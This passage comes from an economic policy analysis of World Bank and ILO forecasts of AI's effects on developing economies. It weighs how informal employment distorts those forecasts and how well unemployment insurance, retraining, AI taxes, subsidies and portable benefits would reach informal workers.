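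The World Bank's 52-country calculation avoids this mistake because its data sources include no readiness index. Cerutti and colleagues treat preparedness and access to technology as separate influences, but the two could overlap because a country with poor digital infrastructure is likely to do badly on both.

A national score also hides differences within a country. A bank in Lagos may have a fast internet connection, trained staff and its own generator, while a trader a few streets away has none of these. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly in organisations like the bank, so a national average probably understates the gains in those jobs and overstates them in informal work.

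### What freed workers do next

Hulten's formula treats labour that AI saves as a gain because the workers can produce something else. In the $1,000 million example economy, the 0.75 per cent gain consists entirely of what those workers go on to produce.

If half of the displaced workers find equally productive jobs and half take informal work that is a third as productive, the gain falls to 0.5 per cent. If all of them take such work, it falls to 0.25 per cent. If they become street traders and only take customers from other traders, the country gains nothing, even though AI has worked as the forecaster expected.

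Movement in the other direction could matter even more. Suppose AI helps registered firms expand, and 1 per cent of a country's workers move from informal to formal jobs, raising their output from half the national average to twice the average. GDP would rise by 1.5 per cent, double the direct gain from AI. This calculation is generous, because the new employees also need equipment and may be less productive than the firms' existing staff, but it shows that a small shift between sectors can outweigh the saving on tasks.

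The World Bank acknowledges that AI can raise or lower productivity by moving workers between sectors, but its 52-country calculation does not include such moves. The report describes a detailed model of them for Poland alone, and the result depends heavily on how easily people can change jobs. Only about 9 per cent of Polish workers are informal, so the model offers little evidence about a country where workers who move are most likely to enter the informal sector.

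The movement of workers probably matters more for actual growth than the other effects of informality, but nobody knows its size or even its direction. The choice of weights is the most serious error that forecasters could correct now. In the invented country, weighting by jobs cut the forecast to about a third of its correct value, while omitting 30 per cent of output changed a forecast of 0.75 per cent to between 0.525 and 1.125 per cent under the more favourable assumptions.

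### A small error for the world and a large one for a country

These errors hardly affect the world total, because developing economies have a fairly small weight in it. Kose and Stamm estimate potential growth without AI at 2.2 per cent for the world and 4.1 per cent for developing economies. The World Bank's figure for advanced economies is 1.2 per cent. The three figures are consistent only if developing economies have a weight of about one-third.

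In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI adds about 1.9 percentage points to world growth. Advanced economies contribute 1.6 points (two-thirds of 2.4) and developing economies less than 0.3 (a third of 0.8). A 50 per cent error in the gain for developing economies, in either direction, would change the world figure by only 0.13 points, or 7 per cent. A 7 per cent error in the gain for advanced economies would change it almost as much.

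Measuring output at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, makes informality matter more. Developing economies produce around 60 per cent of world output on this measure, so the same error would change the world figure by 17 per cent.

An error of half is serious for a single developing country. A forecast gain of 0.8 percentage points a year could turn out to be 0.4 or 1.2, so an economy that would otherwise grow by 4.1 per cent a year would grow by 4.5 or 5.3 per cent. After ten years, its GDP would be about 8 per cent higher at the faster rate than at the slower one. A finance ministry that borrowed based on the higher forecast could collect much less tax than it expected, and the shortfall would be worse if much of the growth came from businesses that pay no tax. Low-income countries produce less than 1 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates,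 so doubling the forecast gain for all of them would not visibly change the global figure.

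## The World Bank's policy advice and its fit with informal economies

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* bases its advice to governments on many of the figures in the previous sections. It recommends that developing countries start using AI quickly, because AI threatens few of their jobs and could supply expertise they lack. Critics accept much of the Bank's evidence but disagree about which effects will come first and what counts as a good job. Several common remedies for workers who lose out also depend on an employer, a payslip or a tax record, which most workers in poorer countries don't have.

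### Adopt, adapt, then advance

The World Bank describes three stages. A country adopts AI when its people use existing products, such as a chatbot that drafts letters. It adapts AI when local firms or agencies adjust those products to local languages, laws and conditions. It advances AI when it builds leading models. The Bank expects adaptation to bring developing countries the largest gains and thinks few of them can afford to build leading models soon. Five American companies were due to invest about $775 billion in 2026, more than the GDP of Argentina.

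Adaptation matters because AI tools often work poorly outside the settings they were built for. One medical tool in Nigeria recommended too many laboratory tests because its training data came from high-income countries.

The Bank favours "small AI", meaning tools that do a narrow job and work on a phone or through text messages and voice calls. Nuru, an app that can run offline, diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers. Pupils in Ghana used Rori, a maths tutor that works by text message, for two half-hour sessions a week. Over eight months they gained nearly a year of learning, at about $5 per pupil.

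Even small AI needs electricity, a phone network and users with basic skills, so the Bank puts these first. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 per cent of rural schools have no regular electricity, 68 per cent have no consistent internet access, and 89 per cent of ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text. Local computing power and AI engineers matter only once a country starts adapting AI. In its 2024 study of exposure, the IMF similarly advised less prepared countries to begin with digital infrastructure and skills.

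AI companies mostly appear in the Bank's report as providers of training and computing power. Microsoft's Mesh platform offers AI-focused learning to more than a million very small businesses in Kenya each month. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft have worked with governments to give start-ups access to cloud computing. This help may be useful, but it also brings the companies customers. The number of people reached does not show how many earned more.

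### Why a low risk to jobs becomes a reason to hurry

The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 per cent of jobs in developing countries and raise productivity in another 16.2 per cent. It adds that these countries are short of experts. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7. The Bank therefore argues that governments have more to gain than to lose if AI can supply some of the missing expertise while displacing few workers. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, called AI a "lifeline" for developing economies and told them to hurry.

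The Bank's case for acting quickly depends on two claims. It argues that the countries that gained most from electricity and computers were those that built the foundations early. It also reports that the share of notable new AI models released openly has fallen since 2020, so adapting other people's models may become harder. A low risk of job losses is not in itself a reason to hurry, since it could equally give a government time to wait for better evidence.

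The best case for the programme is independent of the job figures. Software that reads scans replaces nobody in a clinic without a radiologist. Farmers score very low on indices of exposure to AI, yet weather forecasts made with AI helped some farmers in the Indian state of Telangana save as much as $560. Rejecting AI would not protect call-centre workers, because their clients abroad can still automate the work. Electricity and literacy would be worth having even if AI fell short of expectations.

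The case for buying AI tools on a large scale is weaker. A review for the Bank's report found 9,762 studies of AI in health care. Only 57 tested tools for front-line care with real patients and staff in places with few resources, and only 17 of those measured whether the tool itself improved health, quality of care or efficiency. The Bank acknowledges this gap and asks governments to evaluate tools before expanding their use. A government can follow that advice and still move quickly on electricity, schools and cheap trials.

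### Whether disruption will arrive before the benefits

In their ILO paper, Gmyrek and colleagues warn that AI may disrupt jobs in developing countries before it makes workers more productive, because the office staff it could replace are mostly online, while many of the workers it could help are not. Two of the paper's three authors work for the World Bank, and the Bank's report takes its exposure figures from their research, so this is not simply a dispute between two institutions.

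Gmyrek and colleagues worry most that AI may prevent some careers from beginning. In today's rich countries, clerical jobs gave many people a route into secure work and helped women enter the workforce. In upper-middle-income countries, AI could automate about 10 per cent of women's jobs and 6 per cent of men's. It could automate 10.4 per cent of jobs held by people aged 16 to 35, but 4.3 per cent of those held by people aged 56 to 65. Gmyrek and colleagues compare the danger to premature deindustrialisation, in which countries lose factory jobs before becoming rich.

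A count of existing jobs at risk cannot measure the loss of jobs that would otherwise have been created. Suppose a country with 20 million workers has 600,000 office jobs, a number that would normally grow by 5 per cent a year. If AI stops that growth but no employer dismisses anyone, the country will have about 377,000 fewer office jobs after ten years than it would have had. The initial count would have put the share of jobs at risk at only 3 per cent.

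The Bank accepts part of this argument. It says the jobs lost so far are few but important, because services such as software and finance provide a growing share of middle-class work. It also reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries on one large freelance platform fell 39 per cent in 2025, though other studies find that AI increases outsourcing or has no measurable effect on it.

Existing evidence does not show which effect comes first. Job advertisements in South Asia fell sharply for the most replaceable office work, which is consistent with the ILO paper's argument, but the average developing country showed no clear effect. Nobody has measured the gains to connected and unconnected workers over the same period. The ILO paper's other main finding, that exposure indices overstate AI's effect in poorer countries, weakens both arguments because it implies fewer lost jobs and fewer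 improved ones.

### Whether AI will bring good jobs

Labour-rights critics object more to the Bank's promise of "more and better jobs" than to its forecasts. Simet (2026), in *AI Has a Labor Problem*, uses the experience of platform workers to argue that AI will not deliver better jobs without strong regulation. A reprint in Common Dreams, *How the World Bank Can Ensure AI Jobs Are Really 'Better'* (2026), defines a better job as one with a living wage, protection during illness or injury, and the power to negotiate conditions. Human Rights Watch's *AI Already Runs the Gig Economy* (2026) rejects flexibility as a defence of gig work. It argues that workers who choose their own hours still need protection from poverty wages and arbitrary dismissal, and that a business that depends on evading workers' rights needs regulating.

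Some of the critics' evidence comes from the Bank's own report. Kenyan workers who labelled data for leading AI models earned as little as $1.32 to $2.00 an hour in 2023, when the minimum wage was about $1.20. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that some data workers in Africa and Asia work up to 20 hours a day. It cites a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million data labourers, but that range probably covers all kinds of online gig workers.

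Better data could show how many AI-related jobs appear, what they pay after expenses, and whether workers would otherwise have earned less, but it could not settle which comparison matters. If a data labeller who used to earn 80 cents an hour selling clothes now earns $1.32, her pay has risen by 65 per cent, which an economist might count as a success. A labour-rights campaigner could accept these figures and still call it a bad job because she has no sick pay and cannot contest a dismissal.

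The dispute over regulation involves both facts and values. The Bank wants governments to start with voluntary industry standards and use existing laws where the standards fail, because many governments have little capacity to regulate and the technology changes quickly. It wants any new AI rules to avoid unnecessary barriers. Researchers could study how much a rule slows the spread of AI, but how much delay to accept for a right to appeal against dismissal is a value judgment. The dispute began before ChatGPT. According to Devex's *Civil society slams flagship World Bank report on the future of work*, campaigners accused the Bank's 2019 report of underplaying automation and promoting deregulation at workers' expense.

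### How many people social protection reaches

Governments can make disruption less harmful by supporting people who lose work. The World Bank reports that 1.6 billion people in developing countries have no social protection, such as pensions, insurance or cash transfers, and that another 400 million receive too little. It calls them "workers", but it must mean the whole population, because it also counts 4.7 billion covered "workers", more than the world's workforce. In low-income countries, three out of four people receive nothing.

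Worldwide, 70 per cent of formal-sector workers contribute to at least one scheme, compared with 37 per cent of informal workers. The figure for informal workers seems surprisingly high, since many countries classify employees as informal because nobody pays contributions for them. China's rural pension system, which has enrolled hundreds of millions of informal workers, probably accounts for much of that figure. In many other developing countries, 60 to 80 per cent of workers are outside formal social insurance.

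Four common recommendations depend on different conditions, and they differ in how well they would remain sound if the true exposure or adoption figure were 50% lower or higher than the published one.

### Unemployment insurance without a payroll record

Unemployment insurance pays people who had a job, contributed to the fund and then lost the job. Administrators usually verify this from employers' payroll records. In Nigeria, 93.2 per cent of workers were in informal employment in 2024, so a payroll-based fund could cover at most about 7 per cent of workers. A trader who loses half her customers would not qualify even if she had contributed, because she has not lost a job.

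Insurance may suit losses caused by AI better than Nigeria's overall rate suggests, because office staff are the most exposed to automation and are more likely than farmers or traders to have formal jobs. If AI threatened 3 per cent of a country's jobs and half of those were formal, a payroll-based fund could protect half of the workers at risk, but it would not cover undeclared clerks doing the same work.

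Chile has made its unemployment insurance easier to carry between jobs by giving each worker an individual savings account, which a shared solidarity fund adds to. This helps people who move from one formal job to another, but contributions still depend on having an employment contract.

The Bank also proposes systems that expand support automatically when they detect a shock, such as a jump in unemployment claims within an occupation. This signal would fail where few people can claim. If 1,000 Nigerian clerks lost undeclared jobs, claims would not rise. The Bank suggests job advertisements and platform records as further signals, but these would mostly miss the same clerks. Repeated household surveys would be slower but would include them.

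Insurance for formal workers would still work if estimates of their exposure to AI were off by half, because the fund could adjust contributions as claims came in. Lower adoption would mean fewer claims. The recommendation fails for most informal workers at any level of exposure.

### Retraining without an employer

The Bank finds that employers are the main source of adult learning in most countries and recommends tax credits and grants to encourage more training at work. Its chart of who pays for the training of people aged 35 to 44 covers 28 countries, all high-income. It also reports that 74 per cent of workers in Brazil, India, Britain and the United States prefer to learn through their employer, an option that self-employed workers such as street traders do not have.

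In India, 88.4 per cent of workers were informal in 2024. A tax credit for training could reach some undeclared staff in registered firms, but a firm is unlikely to claim the credit for workers it hides from the tax office. Training policy has a stronger base in Brazil, where 36.5 per cent of workers are informal and the industrial training service designs courses with employers. The service enrols 2.2 million students a year, equal to about 2 per cent of the country's workers.

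The Bank acknowledges that governments may have to pay for informal workers' courses themselves. Kenya's Ajira Digital programme offers courses designed for informal and gig workers. But upper-middle-income countries spend less than 0.1 per cent of GDP on programmes that help people find or train for work, and poorer countries spend even less. Even when a course is free, a trader who attends it loses a day's sales.

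If the forecasts were wrong, specialised training would lose the most value. If a government trained 100,000 people for AI-related jobs and adoption turned out to be half what it expected, about 50,000 might not find such work. Reading, arithmetic and basic computer skills would keep most of their value. Workers in the United States who learn skills they can use in many jobs earn more than those who train for AI-intensive occupations, though nobody has shown that the same holds in India.

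### Taxing gains that may arise abroad

Another common proposal is to tax the profits from AI and use the money for cash transfers. The Bank suggests a narrower version, in which platforms and large firms that gain from AI pay fees towards retraining. Either plan works only if the profits appear in a country that can tax them. When an American company replaces a call centre in Manila with software, the savings appear in the United States, while the Philippines loses the payroll taxes.

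Bangladesh had a GDP of about $458 billion in 2025. The World Bank's most optimistic figure for AI's contribution to growth in developing economies is 0.8 percentage points a year. If AI added that much to Bangladesh's growth and the government collected a tenth of the extra output, revenue would rise by about $370 million in the first year, or roughly $2 for each of the country's 175 million people. After ten years, GDP would be about 8 per cent higher than without AI. With the economy and population at today's size, the extra revenue would be about $3.7 billion a year, or $21 per person.

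That later sum would be substantial, at 0.8 per cent of GDP, compared with the 3.7 per cent that lower-middle-income countries spend on social protection on average. But it would arrive years after the first job losses, and it would be much smaller if the growth occurred in informal businesses that pay no tax.

This recommendation is the most sensitive to measurement errors. If exposure or adoption were half the expected level, revenue after ten years would be roughly half the forecast, or about $10 per person. A government that had promised transfers based on the forecast would have to cut them or borrow.

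Other sources of money depend less on AI. The Bank calculates that subsidies for fossil fuels, farming and fishing cost 8 per cent of global GDP, and recommends moving some of that money to social protection. It also suggests international loans on easy terms to cover initial costs.

### Subsidised AI tools for very small businesses

Subsidies address a real obstacle, since lack of knowledge and high cost were the most common reasons firms in the Bank's survey gave for not using AI. Paying can also be difficult because many AI companies sell access only to people with bank cards. In low-income countries, 8.5 per cent of people have a debit card and 1.8 per cent a credit card. A voucher that a trader could redeem by mobile money would avoid this problem.

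Cheaper AI subscriptions do not help people who lack internet access. In the richest fifth of Malian households, about 26 per cent of workers have jobs that AI could improve, according to Gmyrek and colleagues, but only 22 per cent of those workers seem to have internet access. The shares are lower in poorer households. AI tools that work through voice calls on basic phones could reach some workers without internet access, including those who cannot read, if the tools understand their language. Most African languages have fewer than ten hours of clearly licensed and usable recordings for training speech systems.

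The AI adviser in the Kenyan trial may have helped stronger businesses but left weaker ones worse off. Subsidizing access for every small business could therefore make some poor owners poorer at public expense. Governments could limit this risk by starting with tools that do one task, such as identifying a crop disease, and comparing users with similar people who do not yet have the tool.

If measured exposure were off by half, it would matter little for a subsidised farming tool, because the indices barely count farmers. Lower adoption would also cost a government little if it paid for each use, but much more if it had built a data centre that customers never used. The subsidy's value depends mainly on what the tool does for each user, which neither exposure nor adoption measures.

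### Benefits that do not depend on an employer

Several middle- and low-income countries already support informal workers without waiting for them to get formal jobs.

| Programme | What it provides | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Bolsa Família, Brazil | tax-funded cash for poor families | a displaced clerk may not be poor enough to qualify |
| Novissi, Togo | cash by mobile phone for informal workers during the pandemic | temporary |
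| EjoHeza, Rwanda | a savings account that stays with the worker | little use to people with nothing to save |
| Pension subsidies, Thailand | help with contributions for informal workers | no income during a working life |
| Gig Workers Act, Malaysia | social security without employee status | omits informal workers outside gig work |

Non-contributory cash transfers have the fewest requirements because the state pays them from general taxes, so recipients need neither an employer nor a record of contributions. Paying $5 a month to the poorest fifth of Bangladesh's population would cost about $2.1 billion a year before administration, or just under 0.5 per cent of GDP. The first year's AI revenue in the earlier example would cover about a sixth of that. The main difficulty is identifying who is eligible. In Bangladesh, an algorithm based on phone records identified poor households less accurately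 than traditional methods.

Portable benefits stay with workers when they change jobs. Rwanda's EjoHeza savings scheme, for example, has no minimum contribution, which suits people with irregular earnings, and the government pays its running costs. The scheme reached 3 million savers in five years. But savings protect people much less than insurance does. Someone who saves $1 a week has $52 after a year, whereas an insurance fund can pay a claimant far more than they contributed.

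The Center for Global Development argues more broadly for separating health cover, pensions and unemployment support from formal jobs. Requiring employers to fund these benefits makes hiring more expensive, and some firms respond by hiring off the books. Funding them from general taxes would spread the cost more widely. The think tank expects opposition from public-sector unions, from formal workers who have paid contributions for years, and from the agencies that run the current schemes. Informal workers would gain, but they are poorly organised and have less political influence.

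The article argues that the reform would be necessary even if AI changed little, because 1.2 billion young people will reach working age over the next decade and only about 420 million can expect to find a job. This argument does not depend on forecasts of AI's impact, which is useful because the article overstates one of them. It says Acemoglu estimates an American productivity gain of 0.5 percentage points a year, several times his actual estimate.

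Tax-funded and portable benefits would still be useful if estimates of AI exposure or adoption were badly wrong, because they can also help people who lose income through illness, drought or falling prices. The World Bank's suggestion that governments give priority for subsidies to the workers at highest risk of displacement by AI depends more on accurate estimates, because officials would have to know who those workers are. The Bank puts the number of highly exposed workers who are poorly equipped to use AI at about 43 million, which it equates to 10 per cent of employment in developing countries. But 10 per cent would be about 300 million people. Governments could pay anyone whose income had fallen sharply without knowing which figure is right, though they would still need a way to verify irregular earnings.

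### Grab's proposal to measure success differently

In a guest column for the IMF's magazine, Grab's chief executive, Tan, argues that governments should stop judging policy mainly by how many workers become formal. He proposes measures such as how much workers' earnings vary, whether they use several platforms, and whether they can get credit. He also wants governments to fund AI training the way they fund roads, and Southeast Asian countries to coordinate their AI rules.

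Grab has a direct interest in all of this. It lends to its drivers and merchants, so it would score well on access to credit. It also provides training, and common rules would lower its costs of operating across borders. Tan praises Malaysia's Gig Workers Act, which extends social security to gig workers without making them employees. This also spares platforms many of an employer's obligations.

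The proposal still has merit. The Center for Global Development cites research by the economists Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer showing that informal firms rarely become formal, even when registration gets cheaper. A programme that made a trader's income more stable would look like a failure if officials counted only registrations. Half of the drivers who borrow from Grab say they did so to avoid unlicensed lenders, a benefit that formalisation rates would not capture.

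Bad outcomes could look like improvements if governments used Tan's measures alone. A driver who earns $40 one week and $80 the next averages $60. If an algorithm changes that to a steady $45 a week, her income stops fluctuating but falls by a quarter. Access to credit can rise while borrowers fall deeper into debt, and Grab deducts repayments from drivers' daily earnings. Governments would also need to measure hours worked, total debt, injury cover and average earnings after fuel and other costs.

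These measures would remain useful even if estimates of AI exposure or adoption were off by half, because they record what happens to workers rather than what a model predicts. They do not settle the disagreement with Human Rights Watch, which treats protection from arbitrary dismissal as a right. On that view, steady earnings and a loan would not make up for the lack of protection.
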